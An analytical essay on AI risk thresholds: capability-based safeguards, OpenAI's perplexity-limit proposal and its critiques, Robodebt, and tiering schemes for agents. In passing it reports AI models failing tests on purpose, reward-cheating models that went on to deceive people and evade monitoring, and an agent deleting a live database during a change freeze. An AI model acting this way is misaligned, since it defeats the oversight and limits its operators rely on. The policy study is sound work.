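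Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an easier version in which people only had to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with just the internet. Writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working weapon, so the result didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could no longer rule it out, and switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

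The policy calls these safeguards ASL-3 protections. The plans that Anthropic (2026) published in 2024 had four layers: limits on who can use the model and how, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for misuse afterwards, and a procedure for closing any gaps found. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it without any filters.

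The developer then has to test the safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the filters. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher threshold, the argument has to cover well-funded teams as well. So a more dangerous capability requires both more protection and more evidence that the protection works.

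### "It could not do this if it tried"

For a model below a threshold, the developer usually relies on an inability argument to show that the model lacks the abilities a given disaster would require. Testers do their best to bring out those abilities, with the filters off and with good tools, on tasks easier than the real one. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it would also fail at the real task.

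This argument works very well for a weak model, because nobody has to know whether the filters work or how the model would behave if it had the chance. But it no longer holds once the model starts passing the tests, and the developer then has to show that something else prevents the harm.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities that a model has dangerous tendencies, that it can act on them, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.05%. An upgrade that raises the second probability to 80% raises that chance to 4%. To get back to 0.05%, the developer would have to show, for example, that the chance of dangerous tendencies is only 1% and that the safeguards fail about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and much of the problem is that real estimates of the first and third probabilities would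 be little better than guesses.

Requirements triggered by measured capability are the main exception to the principle that a system's role should determine its requirements. An upgraded model may need a new safety argument even if its users, tools and permissions stay the same. The tolerable level of risk hasn't changed, but the easiest way to show that the model stays within it no longer works.

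In its policy, Anthropic writes that the case for a model's safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but as risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects the case to include restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

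A test puts an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. A model that gets everything right may be barely good enough to do so or far better. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by putting upper limits on risk in this way, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Models could still fail those tests, but failing to solve a famous mathematical problem is weak evidence of whether a model could sabotage a computer system.

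The failures also have to be genuine, because a model that recognises a test could fail on purpose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on a series of claims, the first of which is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

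METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It judged the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

A judgement based on limited capability is reassuring about the July models but not about their successors. Each improvement in capability weakens that judgement, so the safeguards have to become convincing before it no longer holds.

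### A threshold for the speed of progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI improves. If AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI replaces its researchers, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause.

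The normal rate of progress is either the rate expected without much help from AI or the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

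METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the day before the filing, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier judgement was about a single model, while the filing was about where the research is heading.

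Acting on a forecast allows time to build safeguards. The policy's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for signs of trouble, and risk reports reviewed by outsiders. But a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could lower its forecast slightly, and it would hold most of the evidence needed to tell whether the forecast was sound.

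### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested thresholds that the whole industry would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and proposed "common limits" based on this and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

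Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the broader case in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

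This is close to the opposite of easing requirements at human parity. Scrutiny would increase the further a system is above parity, because people are less able to check a system the further it is ahead of them. Bainbridge had the same worry about asking operators to judge a computer that makes better decisions than they do. No limit has a number yet, though. Pachocki didn't say where the first should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

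### What perplexity measures

AI developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

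Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. The perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving every correct token a 37% probability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be, and he expects current methods of auditing models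 to work less well by then.

These differences look small, but progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The new rate is based on only a few models, so it could easily change.

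Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number, is available early, and doesn't top out the way exams do. A developer can also calculate it without guessing which dangerous abilities to test for. But it doesn't directly measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In a 2022 experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at predicting the next token than fairly small language models, which were far below human level at almost everything else.

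### Gains that perplexity doesn't register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The main one is that the loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and training rewards good results.

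Kaplan's comparison uses a capability score that combines results from many tests. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, recounts. A Chinese technology column, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives more of the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
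|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Such a limit could also have let through more capable models over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

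Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models from their loss and release date. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

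If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does. Nineteen models are not many. The companies behind them were also free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably put more effort into everything else, so 52% may be too low.

Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model that earns rewards for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. The Chinese column cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

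### Comparing scores and gaming them

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Its lower perplexity makes the second model look much better, although both predicted the word equally well.

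Davidmanheim (2026) noticed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the proposed limits would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its models use more tokens per word and would seem closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. They are probably right, because measuring loss per character instead of per token removes the effect. Ivanov made a similar correction.

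Another possible problem is that OpenAI tested models on code. Newer models train on more code than older ones did, which might explain part of the recent improvement. Ivanov got nearly the same results with code, web pages and other text, which makes this less worrying, at least for open models.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score, and it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, such as training on an unusual objective or on data that makes predictions worse in ways that don't matter to customers. Larsen and colleagues think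 auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

Perplexity can be misleading even without cheating, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two words. One gives the right word a 51% probability every time, so its first choice is always right, and its perplexity is 1.96. The other gives the right word a 99% probability nine times and 10% once, so it gets one choice wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.27. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that choosing the model with lower perplexity won't always select the more accurate one.

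### Using several measures

Pachocki acknowledged much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from the essay: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't identify specific dangers that anyone could act on, they don't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. The last matters because some text is inherently unpredictable. A model with a loss of 0.70 has almost reached the minimum if that minimum is 0.65, but could still improve a lot if it is 0.40. The proposal was always to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

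The possible measures fail in different ways:

| Measure | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient methods |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning and better tools |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that testers didn't look for or a model concealed |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Once the AI is at work | Dangers unrelated to research |

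Requiring a company to stay within all four limits would make it harder to get a dangerous model through than any single limit would. The o3 model would have stayed within the perplexity limit but might have exceeded a limit on test scores. Using all four would also produce more false alarms, because a model that exceeds just one limit may be harmless, and the developer would then need some way to show this.

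Adding more measures doesn't solve what Larsen and colleagues call overhang. While a limit is in force, researchers keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay that later shrinks is useful, but they would prefer to restrict research on better methods too. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks limiting the models is the wrong approach and would rather cap the compute companies use, or make them wait before using new models.

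Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone could produce strong evidence that it was safe to pass a limit, which is a more basic problem than the choice of metric. The first inability argument stopped holding because a model had become capable, and a limit only delays when developers need a better argument. Lorica suggests tracking whether monitoring is improving as closely as developers track model performance. For a limit to work as OpenAI intends, developers would need to agree on such a measure of monitoring before the first model reaches the limit, while none of them yet knows who would benefit from a lenient measure.

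## Why capability is a poor proxy for risk

Even if developers knew exactly what each model could do, they wouldn't know how much harm it was likely to cause. That also depends on what people let the model do, who uses it, what defences are in place and how the model tends to behave. Capability serves as a proxy for risk because it is easier to measure, but more accurate capability tests don't make it a better proxy.

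### A simple program with a lot of power

In 2015, the Australian government introduced an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme selected people by income averaging, which compared the income they had reported with tax office data. Averaging spreads annual income evenly over the year, although many people who claim benefits work for only part of it.

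Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in every fortnight they claimed, so they appear to owe money.

The arithmetic was correct, and a program that does it has almost none of the capabilities that AI developers test for. The harm came about because the government treated the average as proof. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued some 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each.

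Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that using algorithms to find overpayments was not new. But under Robodebt, an averaged income figure could be enough by itself to create a debt. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet this practice continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

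A rule triggered by high capability would never have applied to Robodebt. The failure can be blamed on government rather than software, since officials ignored warnings about the scheme's legality and could have used the same bad method by hand, though probably on fewer people. But low capability was also part of the problem, because a more capable system that checked each fortnight's payslips would have made fewer mistakes.

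Supporters of capability thresholds can answer that the thresholds are meant for catastrophes such as biological attacks, and that they expect other laws to deal with welfare software. That is reasonable if those laws exist. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, worry that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination. The EU's AI Act could leave a gap too. It treats AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, so a European version of Robodebt might fall outside the Act because it was too simple.

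### Capability is not permission

Developers can also give a very capable system little authority. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They imagine one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, whose user wants a report on how people in the United States use generative AI. The agent could handle this in five ways:

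| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user runs the project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
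| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

A capability test would give the same score in every row. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so human approval doesn't make a deleted file recoverable.

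Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, apply the same idea to robots under the heading "Capability Is Not Permission". Their company is promoting the scheme, in which each authorisation covers one robot, one type of task and one site. The same robot might work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. To earn a moderate level of autonomy in an institution such as a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours. A robot that needed one intervention in 400 hours would pass, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence), nearly five times the permitted rate. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their figures.

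In practice, though, capability and permission are hard to separate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes capability a rough forecast of a system's future role. Limits on what a system is permitted to do also have to be enforced. The Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and a more capable agent may be better at getting around technical limits. A more capable system may therefore need limits that are harder to get around, even if they allow it to do the same things.

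Measuring autonomy separately from capability is also hard. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues propose a different test, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a user gives it increasing help until it does, and the amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level.

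This test is flawed because it gives a low autonomy level to an agent that does badly alone, even if its owner is free to run it unsupervised. Robodebt would have needed a lot of human help to calculate debts correctly, so it might have counted as barely autonomous while it sent people demands for money. A regulator would have to check how much help the system gets as well as how much it needs.

### Defences and access

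The harm a capability does also depends on where people use it and what they use it against. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker might use AI to scan social media, choose targets and write personal emails. None of these steps is malicious in itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

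The same improvement in capability can come with less harm in one place and more in another. In a hypothetical case, an old model's phishing emails fool 5% of the people who receive them and a new model's fool 10%. If a company's filter used to block 80% of such emails and now blocks 95%, the share of all emails sent that succeed falls from 1% to 0.5%. At a company that kept the old filter, the share doubles to 2%.

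Defenders can use the same capabilities as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software vulnerabilities. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. A test of how well a model finds vulnerabilities doesn't measure whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

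*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) distinguishes capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on the environment people put it in. The paper predicts that AI will get power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Organisations ought to behave that way, but in the Robodebt scheme the Australian government gave an unreliable method power over hundreds of thousands of people and kept using it for about three years after public criticism began. Market pressure couldn't help much, because welfare recipients had no other provider to switch to.

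The argument is also weaker for deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly and carefully, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also note that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They therefore argue for investing in defences, because restricting the leading models would delay attackers only briefly.

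Defenders need to know what to prepare for. If a hospital takes two years to replace its old software, and a new hacking ability will be free to download in six months, measuring that ability early is valuable. Capability tests can therefore be a useful warning even to someone who thinks restricting the models is futile.

### When greater skill lowers risk

For many kinds of accident, more capability means less risk. Eide and Holt describe Google DeepMind tests of whether AI models respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. Every major model broke the limits in at least 30% of cases, and smaller models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large models in data centres. The tests used 2025 models, such as GPT-5, so the 30% figure may be out of date. But if the gap between small and large models persists, a rule that burdens only large models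 could push robot makers towards smaller, less safe ones.

The risk of misuse usually rises with capability, since a model that is better at chemistry can help a poisoner as well as a pharmacist. Suppose an upgrade cuts expected losses from accidents from $10 million a year to $2 million, but raises expected losses from misuse from $1 million to $4 million. The total falls from $11 million to $6 million, so a rule that blocked the upgrade would cost society $5 million a year. A rule that required better filters against misuse might keep most of the gain and reduce the remaining losses.

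The objection is therefore strong against rules that only stop or delay capable models, but much weaker against rules that require safeguards for a specific danger. Anthropic's weapons threshold is mostly the second kind of rule. Even such safeguards have a downside. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make their models useless at finding software bugs, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers train their own models.

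### What a system tends to do

Two agents can be equally capable of deleting a database, while one does it once in every thousand tasks and the other once in every million. A capability test would give them the same score.

A bad tendency isn't enough to cause harm either. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) observes that nobody was hurt because it was only a web app and couldn't directly harm anyone. The same tendency in an agent with access to people's email or bank accounts would have been much more dangerous.

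A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its abilities. A systematic study of harmlessness tests, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could then raise a model's "safety" score by making it more capable, even if its behavior didn't improve. A model may also behave well only in situations that resemble its tests.

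Capability tests still matter, because a model can't cause a harm that is beyond its abilities, whatever its tendencies. But once a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of a harm, the developer needs evidence about how the model behaves, even if that evidence is hard to get.

### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. It describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it only to pick out models for a closer look. It considers capability a better proxy and recommends using it to trigger safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as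 broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds best in principle, but they recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose five groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 40% of them can get a model's help despite its filters, and that help raises a group's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is

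5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year

or one every 25 years. If society tolerates only one extra attack every 100 years, the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point. A developer could use that figure as its capability threshold and design a test around it.

But nobody knows how many groups there are. If there is one, the threshold should be 2.5 percentage points, and if there are 50, it should be 0.05. The developer can test how much its model helps, but governments hold most of the intelligence about potential attackers. The capability test is more reliable because it leaves out the attackers, who are the most uncertain part of the problem.

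Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, as in this example. Developers can also use the method to tell when a capability threshold is outdated. If the developer let anyone download the model, all five groups could use it instead of 40% of them. The threshold should then fall from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

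A company could abuse this method by assuming that there are few attackers or that its filters work well. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step, so nobody can easily steer the final figure. They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears that risk.

### Cheap filters for light duties

How good a proxy has to be depends on the kind of regulation it triggers. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

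Suppose 100 models exceed a compute threshold and only five of them are dangerous. If developers only have to register these models, at $50,000 each, they spend $4.75 million registering the 95 harmless ones. If the rule instead bans the models, it keeps those 95 harmless products from the public. The proxy is equally inaccurate in both cases, but its mistakes do far more harm under a ban.

Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Compute is a suitable basis for process rules, partly because it is known early. Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can help verify it and that using less of it generally produces a less capable model. The number of users would help identify widely used models, but nobody knows it before release.

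Some process rules are burdensome, however. The 15 goals that Casper and colleagues list include independent risk assessments, which cost much more than filling in a form. They reply that leading developers have already promised to meet many of these goals. Critics also fear that registration will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

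Narayanan and Kapoor are far more sceptical of restrictions based on speculative risks, and Casper and colleagues criticise them for this scepticism. But Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and better monitoring of how people use AI. The two sides disagree much more about restricting models than about collecting information on them.

A filter based on training compute is easy to apply, but Heim and Koessler accept that it could miss some dangerous models trained with little compute. They think most AI requirements shouldn't depend on compute at all.

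### One agent in five schemes

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI agent to look for overpaid benefits. It reviews 2,000 cases a year in one town and wrongly finds a debt in 5% of them. An officer has to approve every notice, and officers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 people a year receive a wrongful demand. The table shows how requirements would change under five ways of setting them if the agency changed only one thing.

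| Change | Tier by capability | Tier by use | Tier by authority | Tier by exposure | Estimated wrongful demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model cuts errors to 1% | May rise | Same | Same | Same | Fall from 20 to 4 |
| The agent sends notices without approval | Same | Same | Rises | Same | Rise to 100 |
| The agent reviews a million cases across the country | Same | Same | Same | Rises | Rise to 10,000 |
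| The agent looks for unclaimed benefits instead of debts | Same | Probably falls | Same | Same | Fall to 0 |

A tier based on capability changes only when the model improves, which makes the service safer. It stays the same when the service expands nationwide or starts acting without supervision, both of which make it more dangerous. A tier based on use is the same for a small, supervised service and a national one that acts alone. Tiers based on authority or exposure each reflect only one of the two dangerous changes.

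Only the estimate responds to all four changes, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If the better model makes so few mistakes that officers stop looking for them, all its mistakes get through, and the agency still sends 20 wrongful demands a year instead of 4.

An agency that wanted lighter requirements could game any of these schemes. To stay below a capability threshold, it could divide the job among several weaker models, or its supplier could run tests that don't show everything the model can do. Under a scheme based on use, it could describe the agent as a tool that helps officers prioritise cases, much as a carmaker can keep its system at Level 2 by declaring that the driver supervises it.

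The agency could stay in a low authority tier by keeping the officer's approval button but giving each officer hundreds of notices a day. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as one needing none. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies' own agents, adopts their five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. Anyone who uses such a scheme should check what the approvers actually do.

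An agency can easily avoid limits on exposure if it can split a national service into 20 regional contracts. The limits also depend on what the regulator counts. The AI Act's test of reach for general-purpose models counts registered business users, so an agency that reviews a million people's benefits could count as a single user.

Estimated risk may be the easiest to manipulate, because one optimistic assumption is enough to lower it. If the agency claimed that officers catch 95% of errors instead of 80%, its estimate would fall from 20 wrongful demands to 5. The agency might not even have to lie, since it could take the 95% from an old trial in which the officers were alert.

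Some of these tricks are easier to detect than others. Once the agent is in use, its logs show how many people it affects, how long officers spend on each notice and how often they reject one. Planted errors can test whether officers catch 80% of mistakes. A regulator could therefore base the tier on use, authority and exposure, and let the agency argue for lighter requirements if it has recently measured its error and catch rates. SORA already does something similar for drones.

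These records don't exist while a developer is still training a model, so compute and early capability tests are reasonable triggers for registration, security and further testing at that stage. These triggers become less useful once the agency deploys the model. If the agency's officers start approving notices in three seconds instead of three minutes, the agent has gained authority and should move up a tier, even though the software hasn't changed.
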